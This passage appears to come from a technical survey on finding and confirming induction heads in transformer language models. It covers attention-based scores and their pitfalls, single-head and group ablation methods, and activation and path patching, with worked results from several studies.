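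Testing the scoring code on handmade attention matrices can catch such errors. A matrix with all its weight at offset T − 1 should score 1, and matrices with all their weight at T or T + 1 should score 0. The expected positions should come from a short sequence worked out on paper, because code checked against its own formula will pass even if the formula is wrong.

### Misleading scores from a correct formula

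A head that always attends T − 1 tokens back, whatever the tokens are, gets a perfect score without being an induction head. Such a head is unlikely for T = 50, but short blocks make this a real problem. With T = 2, the induction offset is 1, so every previous-token head looks like an induction head. With T = 4, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and the three before it scores 0.25. Using a range of block lengths, as Bansal and colleagues did, separates these heads from induction heads, because only an induction head's target moves with the block length. Another check is to compute the same average on random text without repeats, where only fixed-distance heads keep their scores.

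Induction heads can also score too low. In the first copy of a random block there is nothing to match, so a working head often attends to the first token, as *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes. If the code averages the score over both copies, even a perfect head scores only about 0.5.

The start token matters for the same reason, since it gives heads somewhere to attend when they have no match. Olsson and colleagues report that they left it out of their copying test by mistake, and that some heads that matched prefixes on real text then got unusually low scores on the test sequences. The TransformerLens tutorial notes that GPT-2 often behaves more stably with a start token, although its own induction test runs without one. If adding the token sharply raises a head's score, the original score was probably misleading.

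Some heads score well on both prefix matching and copying but have another job. According to *Some common confusion about induction heads*, L5H5, L6H9, L9H6 and L9H9 in GPT-2 small are all in the top 10% on both scores. L5H5 and L6H9 are familiar induction heads, but L9H6 and L9H9 are best known for copying the correct name in the indirect object task. All four correctly count as induction heads under the behavioural definition. But a tool that separates heads by their role in ordinary sentences could reasonably put them in different groups, and it would then lose points if scored against a list of induction heads made from random tokens.

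### Common tokens and rare ones

The choice of random tokens can also affect the result. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested how well Pythia models copy random sequences. Each prompt has a few random tokens, a target token, a random gap, and then the same few tokens again. The model should then predict the target. For example, if "Category 40 ids node" is first followed by "struction", the model should predict "struction" after the second "node".

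The models could do this even though they are very unlikely to have seen such sequences in training, but they did it less well with rarer tokens. Niu and colleagues see this as evidence against treating the behaviour as a symbolic algorithm, which would work equally well for any token. Olsson and colleagues wrote that the rule applies regardless of what A and B are, though they allowed that some heads may specialise in certain kinds of token.

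This finding is about the models' predictions, not the attention of particular heads. The heads might fail to match rare tokens, match them but fail to raise their logits, or do both correctly while another part of the model interferes. Rare tokens also tend to have poorly trained vectors, which could contribute to any of these problems. So the finding doesn't show that prefix-matching scores fall for rare tokens, but it is a good reason to check.

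The usual settings would hide such a fall. Olsson and colleagues excluded the most common and least common tokens, and Bansal and colleagues excluded 4% of the vocabulary at each end. The TransformerLens tutorial draws token numbers from 100 up to 20,000. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, numbered roughly from common to rare, so this range leaves out most of the rarer ones. The tutorial also draws with replacement, so more than one block in five will contain an accidental repeat, which gives some tokens a second possible target.

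One can test whether rarity matters in a given model by computing the score separately for common, moderately common and rare tokens. If a head scores 0.9 on common tokens and 0.4 on rare ones, a tool that doesn't detect the head on rare tokens may be describing the model accurately.

### Where to draw the line

The scores form a continuum, so any list of induction heads depends on the chosen cut-off. The top ten heads below come from the developer's corrected run on GPT-2 small, with blocks of 32 tokens.

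| Head | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|
| L5H5 | 0.93 |
| L7H10 | 0.90 |
| L6H9 | 0.89 |
| L5H1 | 0.86 |
| L7H2 | 0.81 |
| L10H7 | 0.55 |
| L10H1 | 0.50 |
| L9H9 | 0.49 |
| L9H6 | 0.47 |
| L5H0 | 0.44 |

The drop in scores after the fifth head makes it a natural cutoff, though the tenth head still scores about twenty times what uniform attention would give, so its score isn't noise. The lower five heads aren't necessarily weaker versions of the upper five. For example, Wang and colleagues found that L10H7 lowers the logit of the correct name in indirect object sentences, so it may well be suppressing repetition here too. L5H8, the head on which published lists differ, is not among the ten.

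Models don't always have such a clear gap. Olsson and colleagues found that the distribution of scores was sharper in their small models than in their full-scale ones, so the cut-off matters more in the full-scale models, where the correct answer is less certain. A researcher who scores a tool against a list of heads should fix the cut-off before running the tool, and ideally report results for both a stricter and a looser list. For example, a tool that finds all five heads above 0.8 and none of the next five has found every head on the stricter list but only half of those on the looser one.

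*Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses a ratio instead of a raw score. It places one pair A B in each sequence of 256 tokens, ends the sequence with A, and measures each head's attention from that last position to B. The ratio, which the paper calls selectivity, is

selectivity = attention to the target positions / (1/(n − k))

where n is the number of tokens and k the number of target positions. The denominator is roughly the weight each position would get from a head that attended evenly, so the ratio corrects for the length of the text in a way that a raw score does not. The paper assigns a head to a type if its selectivity is at least 30 and counts it as part of the induction circuit if it is at least 50. By the formula, 50 corresponds to an attention weight of about 0.2.

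But the paper's reported values don't fit this formula. Attention can't exceed 1, so with 256 tokens and one target the ratio can't exceed 255, yet the paper reports 681 for an induction head and 27,776 for a previous-token head. These values would make sense if the denominator were the attention the head actually pays to other positions, as in the paper's experiment on a smaller model. The two versions nearly agree around the cut-off of 50, which a head reaches in the second version with a weight of about 0.16 on the target if it spreads its remaining attention evenly. They differ greatly for very focused heads, because the second ratio grows without limit as the remaining attention approaches zero. A head with a ratio of 20,000 may attend to its target only slightly more than one with a ratio of 2,000.

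The cut-off of 50 came from Pythia 410M, where removing all heads above it eliminated the induction behaviour. It is therefore less arbitrary than a number chosen by eye, but the attention test depends on an ablation for its threshold.

### What the scores found in larger models

Bansal and colleagues made the first detailed search for induction heads in a very large open model, OPT-66B. The study is now mostly of historical interest because OPT-66B is far behind current models, but in 2023 the model was the largest dense one of its kind that outsiders could download. It has 64 layers with 72 heads each, 4,608 in total. A small number had high prefix-matching scores, all in layer 31 or above. More had high copying scores, mostly in layer 41 or above. Only a few had both.

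Bansal and colleagues then asked whether the model uses these heads for in-context learning. They ranked all heads by a gradient-based measure of importance on 14 language tasks and removed the least important ones in steps. After losing 20% of its heads, the model kept most of its total prefix-matching score, which began to fall steeply only after 40%. So heads with little importance for the tasks also tended to match prefixes poorly. The total copying score fell steadily from the start, so even unimportant heads did some copying. Bansal and colleagues claim only that the heads' importance and their scores are correlated.

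The induction heads in OPT-66B are at different depths from those Olsson and colleagues found. In their models with 24 and 40 layers, most induction heads were in the first half of the network, while in their small models without MLPs they were in the last layer. Depth therefore doesn't reliably predict where induction heads are, so the test should cover every head.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* does cover every head in several more recent models, including OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Besides the fixed cut-offs, the paper uses a noise floor for each model, which it estimates by measuring selectivity 500 times for randomly chosen positions instead of the correct target and taking the 99th percentile. The last column below converts the paper's percentages into numbers of heads.

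| Model | Heads in total | Selectivity of 50 or more | With other cut-offs | Above the noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 8 at 100 | about 71 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 6 at 30, 11 at 10 | about 33 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 2 at 100 | about 12 |
| OLMoE | 256 | 4 | 3 at 100, 4 at 30 | about 70 |

The paper concludes that the induction circuit stays small, at 3 to 11 heads, as models grow. That is right for the strong heads, but in some models the count depends heavily on the cut-off. In Pythia 1B, lowering the cut-off from 50 to 30 doubles the list from three heads to six, so a tool that reported all six would have three false positives at the higher cut-off and none at the lower. In OLMoE, the same change adds no heads to the original four, so they form a clearly separate group.

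It is also harder to give each head a single label in larger models. In Pythia 1B, 54% of heads attend mainly to the first token, and in OLMo 1B 78% do. Labelling each head by its strongest pattern would put many induction heads in this group. Head L11H14 in Pythia 410M, for instance, has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for the induction target. The paper therefore measures induction in every head, even when another pattern is stronger.

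Measuring at only one position also causes errors. When the paper repeated its labelling at five positions in a 124-million-parameter model, only 78% of previous-token heads and 79% of heads that attend to their own position kept the same label at all five. The repeated-block test is less prone to these errors because it averages over a whole copy of the block.

A list of heads is also specific to one trained network and may not hold for another with the same architecture. In the paper, a 51-million-parameter model was trained six times, changing only the random seed, and each version was given the task of retrieving a code word from earlier in the text. The six versions relied on different sets of heads, which were all in the first layer in one version and mostly near the end of the network in others. By contrast, when training of the 124-million-parameter model continued on a different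 collection of web text, the same five induction heads stayed above the cut-off. So one can probably keep using a list after modest further training, but a model trained from scratch needs a new one.

The "spectral" part of the paper's method is an attempt to find specialised heads without specifying a pattern in advance. It collects a head's output vectors over many sequences into a matrix and computes the singular values σ_i, which measure how much the outputs vary in different directions. With p_i = σ_i² / Σσ_j², the participation ratio is

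PR = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

PR is 1 if the head always writes in the same direction and larger if its output depends on the content. The method adds up PR − 1 over training, on a logarithmic scale of tokens seen, and ranks the heads by the total.

The ranking finds heads with recognisable functions, but not induction heads in particular. Of the top 30 in the 124-million-parameter model, 14 attended to the current position, 9 to the previous token and only 5 to the induction target. In Pythia 410M, the top 30 included just 3 of the 11 heads that the attention test found. The attention test is clearly better for making a reference list of induction heads, and it needs no checkpoints from earlier in training. Its weakness, shared by all prefix-matching scores, is that it measures only attention, and the paper has no separate test for heads that suppress copying. Some of the heads in the table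 could therefore be suppressing the repeated token, and removing them would test this.

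## Confirming the heads by ablation

A high prefix-matching score shows that a head attends to the right token, but not that the head affects the output. The values it reads might be close to zero, later layers might not use what it writes, or another head might cancel it. The head might even lower the repeated token's logit. Ablation tests for an effect directly. The researcher removes the head's contribution, recomputes all later layers, and measures how much worse the model predicts repeated text. If the predictions improve, the head was suppressing repetition.

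Identifying an induction head requires both the attention pattern and an ablation effect. The ablation effect alone isn't sufficient, because removing a previous-token head also damages induction, although that head doesn't copy the answer to the output.

### Three ways to remove a head

In GPT-2 small, each head produces 64 numbers at each position, which are the weighted average of its values. The layer joins the 12 sets into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by the output matrix. Leaving out a constant term, this is the same as

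layer output = W_1 z_1 + W_2 z_2 + … + W_12 z_12

where z_h stands for the 64 numbers from head h and W_h is the part of the output matrix that applies to them. To ablate head h, one replaces z_h and leaves the other eleven alone.

Zero ablation sets z_h to zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls this a clear test of whether a head is necessary, but zero may be a very unusual value for the head. If a head writes roughly the same vector on every input, later layers can depend on that vector as a fixed offset. Removing it could harm predictions unrelated to what the head computes. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

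Mean ablation replaces z_h with its average over a set of reference texts. This keeps what the head writes in every text and removes what varies, so the choice of reference texts matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Every sentence in the indirect object task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. Similarly, for induction, an average over repeated random sequences removes the identity of the next token but may keep a signal that the head has found a match. An average over random text without repeats removes both.

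Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a different input. The replacement is a value the model really produces, whereas an average of many outputs may not resemble any of them. But if the other input is also a repeated sequence, the head's output will raise the logit of that sequence's next token. The measured damage then includes the effect of adding a wrong answer as well as removing the right one. Taking replacements from text without repeats mostly avoids this, and averaging the results over many replacements reduces the noise.

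Researchers don't always use these names the same way. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes mean ablation as setting a head's attention scores to their mean. If all the scores are equal, the head attends evenly to every position and still outputs an average of what it reads. This removes the head's selectivity but not its output, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from the mean ablation described above.

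### A worked example in GPT-2 small

Huang's audit of head ablation in GPT-2 small shows that a simple experiment can go wrong in many ways. The task is a short version of induction. Each prompt lists four common English words, adds a full stop, and repeats the first three words, so the model should predict the fourth. Huang generated 200 prompts and used half to select heads and half to evaluate them. Huang also tested the model on simple addition to see whether removing the heads affects a task unrelated to copying.

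The audit began with a mistake in existing code for removing a head. The code used a hook, a function that runs at a chosen point in the model and can change the values there, to set 64 of the attention layer's 768 output numbers to zero. But by that point the layer has already multiplied by the output matrix, so each of those numbers is a sum over all twelve heads. The code removed a small part of every head's contribution and left most of the intended head's contribution in place. The correct hook acts just before the multiplication, where each head still has its own 64 numbers.

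Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads. Their effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and the five heads with the largest effects under one version did not overlap with the top five under the other. Checking that the ablation has some effect wouldn't reveal the error, because the faulty hook also changes the model's output. Huang's tests confirm that the correct hook sets only the chosen head's 64 numbers to zero, and that the original output returns when the hook is removed.

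Huang measured the effect of ablation by the log-probability of the correct answer rather than by accuracy. GPT-2 small answers none of the addition problems correctly, so its accuracy there can't fall any further. The model scores 99.5% on the copying task, where accuracy could reveal a large effect but would miss a drop in confidence that leaves the right word ranked first. The log-probability on that task averages −0.83, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 44%, so it has plenty of room to fall.

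With the correct hook and this metric, L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0 had the largest effects on the selection prompts. On the other half of the prompts, removing one of these five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the selected heads, which averaged 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets averaged as much as 0.412.

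This comparison is a fairly weak test. Huang chose the five heads because they had the largest effects, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the prompts (a rank correlation of 0.974). With a ranking that stable, the top five will almost always beat a random five. The result shows that the effects are repeatable, but they may have nothing to do with induction.

The addition task was meant to test whether the heads' effect is specific to copying, and the evidence that it is specific is weak. The five heads' average effect on copying was 0.139 larger than their effect on addition, which implies that removing them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27. About 8% of random sets did at least as well on this measure of specificity (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 prompts per task, where the difference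 shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. Removing the five heads still clearly hurt copying more than removing either set of controls did. But addition isn't an ideal comparison, because the model can't do it. A change in the log-probability of a correct sum may reflect something other than lost arithmetic ability.

Huang claims only that removing these heads has a repeatable effect, not that they perform induction. All the ablations set the head's output to zero, and Huang lists mean ablation and resampling as remaining checks.

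### Different heads from the usual list

Huang doesn't compare the five heads with the known induction heads of GPT-2 small. They include none of the five strongest induction heads in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, which are all in layers 5 to 7. They also don't include L5H8 or any of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the developer's corrected run. In a comment on Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum also places the likely induction heads of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models mostly in the middle layers or later.

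Three of Huang's heads are in the first layer, where the standard mechanism is impossible. So the explanation can't simply be that the usual list missed a few induction heads.

Many later computations, including the induction circuit, may depend on these early heads. The poor specificity in GPT-2 small fits this explanation. Huang repeated the study on DistilGPT2, a smaller, six-layer model, and again found three of the top five heads in the first layer and one in the last. In that model, however, the effect was much larger on copying than on addition (p = 0.001). Perhaps the early heads there provide something that copying needs and addition doesn't, such as information about neighbouring words.

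The result could also be an artifact of zero ablation. If L0H0 writes a large constant vector, setting its output to zero would disturb every later layer, and the head would look important regardless of what it computes. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would test this with little extra work.

Another weakness is that the prompts all have the same layout, with the answer always the fourth word. A head could therefore help by attending to a fixed position, without matching any tokens, and first-layer heads can do this. Varying the number of words in the list would distinguish positional attention from induction.

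The known induction heads may matter a great deal as a group but little individually. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* supports at least the first part of this. It reports that replacing the outputs of the five usual heads with their means removed 60.8% of GPT-2 small's induction gain, the paper's measure of in-context copying. So the usual list contains heads that the model relies on, at least for long blocks of random tokens.

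Probably more than one of these explanations is correct. The mismatch limits what the reference list can be used to test. Ranking heads by the effect of removing them one at a time measures something different from looking for an attention pattern. Huang's corrected code would score zero out of five against the usual list, even though there is nothing wrong with it.

### When removing one head changes little

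Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, showed that ablating a single head can be misleading, using a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. They trained it on sequences containing two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from one of the two classes. The model had to give the matching label. The labels changed between sequences, so the model had to find the answer in the context, which it learned to do with 99.99% accuracy.

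All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some extent. But when Singh and colleagues removed them one at a time, only removing the strongest, Head 3, had a noticeable effect, and that lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Judged by this test alone, the other seven heads seem to do nothing.

They then did the reverse, switching off every second-layer head except one. Head 3 alone achieved about 98%, roughly the same as the other seven together. Several of the weaker heads also did well alone, and their performance closely tracked how strongly they attended to the correct label. The heads all contribute to the same answer, and the model has more of them than it needs.

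Additive contributions can go unnoticed. For example, suppose the model chooses between two labels, and each of four heads adds 2 to the correct label's logit.

| Heads left | Lead of the correct label | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 8 | 99.97% |
| Three | 6 | 99.75% |
| One | 2 | 88% |

Removing one head reduces the difference between the logits by a quarter, but it barely changes the probability and doesn't change accuracy. Even log-probability changes little when the model is this close to certainty. The logit difference is the better measure here because it falls by the same amount for each head removed.

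The indirect object circuit has a different kind of redundancy, in which other heads take over when the main name-copying heads are removed. The logit difference after ablation therefore also doesn't show how much the removed heads normally contribute. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, might be the cause. The model Singh and colleagues studied developed redundant heads without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for redundancy in general, though it might still encourage the kind of replacement seen in GPT-2 small.

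Singh and colleagues also trained versions with only one active head in the second layer, and each learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning, even though the finished model can do without them. The first layer was also redundant, with three previous-token heads feeding the second layer. Each could support above-chance performance in at least one of the strongest induction heads, so removing a single previous-token head may also change little.

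This was a tiny model trained on an artificial task, but the results in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* suggest that larger language models have a similar problem. The paper uses a model's weights to divide its heads into communities whose members are well placed to pass information to one another. It then removes all or part of the community that contains most of the top induction heads. The table gives the percentage of the induction gain that each removal destroyed.

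| Model | Top five induction heads | Rest of their community | Whole community | Random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 |

In GPT-2 medium and large, removing the five heads with the highest scores has almost no effect. Other heads can probably do the same work, so this result alone doesn't show that the scores identified the wrong heads. Besides spare induction heads, the rest of the community includes other kinds of heads. In GPT-2 small, one of these is L4H11, the previous-token head, without which the induction heads would have less to match.

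The last column shows why the controls are needed. In GPT-Neo, removing the community destroys all of the induction gain, but removing the same number of random heads from the same layers destroys nearly all of it too. Only two of the 32 heads in each random set had to come from the community. The result for that model is therefore very weak evidence about the community.

### Removing many heads at once

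Because other heads can compensate when one is removed, studies of larger models usually remove a group. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed the 1% and 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from two open models. These are about 10 and 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, and about 23 and 69 of the 2,304 in InternLM2-20B. Crosbie and Shutova used mean ablation, with averages from ordinary English text, and compared the results with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers.

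The main tasks required the model to learn a rule from examples. In the repetition task, for instance, strings such as "X H X H" have the label "Foo" and strings without a pattern have the label "Bar". The centre-embedding task works the same way, with strings such as "X B V B X". The table shows percent accuracy after ten examples, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
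|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, centre-embedding | 75.3 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 70.7 |

Removing about ten heads from Llama-3-8B lowers its score on centre-embedding to near chance, while removing random heads lowers it by about six points. The effect is smaller in InternLM2-20B but still far larger than that of removing random heads.

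Crosbie and Shutova also had a better test of specificity than addition in GPT-2 small. On ordinary language tasks, such as classifying sentiment, they compared performance with ten examples to performance with none. Removing the heads lowered performance with ten examples more on every task they analysed except hate speech detection in Llama-3-8B, and removing heads at random didn't produce this pattern. General damage to the model should lower both, so the larger drop with ten examples suggests that the heads matter particularly for using examples.

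That conclusion is compatible with Şahin and colleagues' finding that a model can learn in context without being good at copying. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the correct label almost always appears among the examples, where the model can copy it, so the results don't show that the heads are essential when the model has to produce something new. Crosbie and Shutova also note that removing some heads can't rule out that other mechanisms contribute.

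They selected the heads by attention, without testing for copying, so the top 3% could include some that suppress repetition. To check that the attention pattern itself mattered, they ran a second experiment called attention knockout. They prevented a head from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier, instead of replacing its output. In the letter tasks, this meant blocking attention to earlier labels, colons and line breaks.

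In Llama-3-8B, blocking the pattern in the top 3% of heads reduced accuracy on repetition to 58.7%, compared with 51.5% when the heads were removed, so most of the damage comes from losing that part of the pattern. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern did more damage than removing the heads, reducing accuracy to 61.2% rather than 72.5%. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend on their pattern. But a head's attention weights still have to sum to one, so a blocked head attends to other tokens and may copy the wrong one. Mean ablation doesn't have this side effect, so the wrong copies could explain the extra damage.

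### Strong scores without strong effects

Ablation would be unnecessary if a head's score always reflected its causal importance. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether it does by trying to strengthen induction during training. They trained models of three sizes, some on ordinary text alone and others on the same kind of text mixed with short copying exercises. The exercises contained 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in their original order, in reverse, or in one of those two orders chosen at random. All models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

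In the two smaller sizes, the exercises made strong induction scores appear in earlier layers and spread them over slightly more heads, but this didn't consistently improve performance on tasks with examples in the prompt. Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer and, as a control, the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in performance on simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing the next item, with the change after random removal in parentheses.

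| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| With copying in order | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With copying in reverse | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With both | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

At every size, removing the top heads did the most damage to the model trained only on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz conclude that ordinary training makes the model depend on a few heads, while the exercises produce more redundant ones.

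The general point is convincing, but the numbers are a fairly weak basis for comparing the training methods. In the smallest model, removing random heads improved performance by 17%, which is almost as large as the effect being measured. Sabry and Belz attribute such gains to noise or a mild regularising effect, but if noise can be that large, it could also explain much of the difference between the rows.

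The selection is also broader than it seems. Sabry and Belz say they selected the top 2% of heads in each layer, but these models have only 12 to 24 heads per layer, so 2% is less than one head. For the scores, they rounded this up to one head. If they did the same for the ablation, they removed one head from every layer, including layers with no induction heads. In the largest model trained on ordinary text, only 12 of the 30 selected heads had a positive induction score.

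A small effect can also mean either that the model does not use induction for these tasks or that it uses so many induction heads that losing one per layer hardly matters. Removing progressively more heads would help distinguish these, because performance should eventually fall sharply compared with random removal only if the model relies on many induction heads.

### Selecting and confirming on separate prompts

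*ObserverBench*, by Vijay Erramilli, has one of the more careful confirmations of a set of heads in a larger model. It tests Qwen2.5-7B on prompts that present three pairs, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and later repeat one of the letters. After "B", the model should favour "blue". The measure is the logit of "blue" minus a kind of average of the logits of "red" and "green", so general changes in confidence mostly cancel out.

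The first version of the study required the model to choose correctly among the three candidates at least 95% of the time. The model scored 92.97%, so Erramilli stopped before looking at any heads. For the second version, he set criteria in advance for which prompts were suitable, rather than lowering the threshold. The main criterion was that the intact model clearly preferred the right answer. About 85% of the prompts met the criteria.

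Erramilli then selected eight of the 784 heads, with at most two from any layer. He used one set of prompts to rank the heads by attention and another for the ablations. He confirmed the eight on 256 further prompts by comparing them with the matched control heads.

| Method | Fall after removing the eight heads | Fall after removing the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 3.454 | 0.170 |
| Zero ablation | 4.080 | 0.528 |

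The eight heads clearly matter under either method. Ablating the controls appeared three times as harmful with zero ablation as with mean ablation, which is what one would expect if setting outputs to zero does some damage regardless of what a head computes. The gap between the two groups is large enough that the choice of method doesn't change the conclusion here, but it could for a single head with an effect of about 0.3.

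Erramilli also tested whether the eight heads act additively, by removing every possible combination and using half of the combinations to predict the effects of the other half. Adding up a separate effect for each head gave an average error of 0.121, and allowing for interactions between pairs reduced this to 0.040. So the heads interact, but the error from simple addition is small compared with the effect of removing all eight, which is about 3.5. Singh and colleagues found something similar in their much smaller model.

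The eight heads help Qwen2.5-7B prefer the right word over the other two candidates, but the model doesn't necessarily rank that word first among all possible words. On the unfiltered prompts, it did so only 24.45% of the time, since other words could also plausibly come next.

### A checklist for a single-head result

1. Check that the code changes only the chosen head's numbers, before the output matrix mixes the heads, and that removing the hook restores the original output.
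2. Measure log-probability, or the difference between logits if the model is nearly certain. Don't rely on accuracy near 0% or 100%.
3. Repeat a zero ablation with mean ablation or resampling, taking the replacements from text without repeats.
4. Choose the head on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another.
5. Compare it with heads from the same layer, chosen without looking at their effects.
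6. Remove the same head on text without repetition that the model handles well. If the damage is similar, the effect isn't specific to induction.
7. If the effect is small, remove the other high-scoring heads as well, then restore them one at a time, before deciding that the head does nothing.
8. If the effect is large, check the head's attention and copying before calling it an induction head.

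## Patching the connections, and how complete the standard account is

Ablation can show that an induction head matters, but not what information it uses. In the standard account, a previous-token head supplies the induction head's keys, the current token supplies its query, and the token it attends to supplies its value. Testing this account requires changing the information that travels along one connection while leaving the rest of the model alone. Researchers usually start with a simpler technique that changes a component's whole output.

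### Activation patching

Activation patching needs a clean input, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted input, which is as similar as possible but lacks whatever triggers the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as three runs. The researcher runs the model once on each input, saving its internal values, and then a third time on one input while inserting a value saved from the other.

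For induction, the clean input could be B C D E B, where the model should predict C. Replacing the first B with F gives the corrupted input F C D E B, where the last token has no earlier B to match. A suitable measure is the logit of C minus the logit of E, since both tokens appear in both inputs.

Inserting a clean value into the corrupted run, often called denoising, tests whether that value is enough to bring the behaviour back:

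share restored = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

Noising, which means inserting a corrupted value into the clean run, tests whether the behaviour depends on that value. The share lost is the drop from the clean difference, divided by the same denominator.

The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose a model has two previous-token heads, and each adds 5 to the induction head's attention score for C when the token before C was B. The induction head's other attention scores are all zero, except perhaps the score for the start token, which many heads attend to when they find no match. The induction head raises each token's logit by 6 times the attention that token receives.

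| Previous-token heads with clean output | Logit difference, start-token score 0 | Logit difference, start-token score 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6.00 | 5.28 |
| One | 5.77 | 0.28 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the middle column, restoring one head recovers 5.77/6.00, or 96%, of the logit difference, while corrupting one head loses only 4%. Either head is enough on its own, so neither is necessary. In the last column, one head can't outweigh the start token, so restoring one head recovers 5% and corrupting one loses 95%. The previous-token heads are identical in both cases, so a researcher who patches in only one direction could easily misjudge them.

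The choice of corrupted input also determines which parts of the circuit patching can reveal. In the example, the last token is B in both inputs, so the induction head's query hardly changes. Patching the query would restore almost nothing, even though the head can't work without it. To study the query, one has to replace the last B instead.

Makou and colleagues do something similar with the copying task of Niu and colleagues, in which a group of tokens appears twice and the model should predict the target that followed the first group. They corrupt the input by replacing the second group with random tokens. Everything before that group is then the same in both runs, including whatever a previous-token head wrote at the target's position. Even a perfect patching tool could therefore fail to detect that this information feeds the induction head's keys. The tester needs to know which values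 differ between the two inputs before deciding what a tool should find.

The result also depends on the type of corruption. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model completes with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of head L5H6 reduced this to 82.5%, while replacing that input with one from a prompt containing a different number left it at 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps to recognise that a number comes before the hyphen, whatever the number is. The noise destroys that information but the other prompt preserves it, so the head appears to matter only in the noise experiment.

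Patching can also create an effect that the intact model doesn't have. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that when an experiment patches only some directions within an internal vector, the inserted value may act through a normally dormant pathway, which makes it look as though those directions carry the information.

### From components to connections

A previous-token head adds its output to the residual stream, where every later component can read it. The induction head may use this output in its keys, queries or values, other heads may use it for something else, and it also affects the logits directly. Activation patching of the head's output changes all of these paths at once. A large effect shows that the output matters somewhere later in the model, but not that the induction head uses it in its keys.

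Path patching restricts the change to one route. To test whether L0H0 feeds the keys of L1H5 in a two-layer model, one would

1. run the model on the clean input and save every head's output;
2. run it on the corrupted input and save L0H0's output;
3. take the clean residual stream that enters the second layer, subtract L0H0's clean output and add its corrupted output;
4. compute L1H5's keys from this altered stream, but its queries and values from the original one;
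5. recompute L1H5's attention and output, keep the clean output of every other head, and compute the logits.

If the logit difference falls, the model uses information that L0H0 sends to those keys. Altering the queries or values in step 4 tests the other two links. Most models rescale the stream before each layer, so step 4 has to repeat the rescaling on the altered stream. In a deeper model, the researcher also has to decide whether to hold the components between the two heads at their clean values or let them respond to the change.

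Wang and colleagues used this technique to trace links in the indirect object circuit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to explanations that involve many routes. They write out the model's computation so that every route has its own copy of the input. For a model with two layers, f₀ and f₁, this gives

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Normally, all four copies of x are the same text. To test the claim that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output, one replaces x₃ with another text and leaves the other three unchanged. If the claim is right, the output won't change.

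This tests the explanation as a whole. The researcher disturbs every route that is unimportant according to the explanation and expects no damage, whereas in the five steps above, the researcher disturbs one link and expects damage.

Causal scrubbing uses the same logic but can test more detailed claims. For example, a researcher might hypothesize that a head treats all full stops alike, and test this by replacing what the head computes at one full stop with what it computes at another. Path patching doesn't test claims of this kind, but it needs only two inputs per test, so it takes less compute.

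### The textbook account on ordinary text

The team that developed causal scrubbing applied it to a language model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. They used the attention patterns to identify L0H0 as a previous-token head and L1H5 and L1H6 as induction heads.

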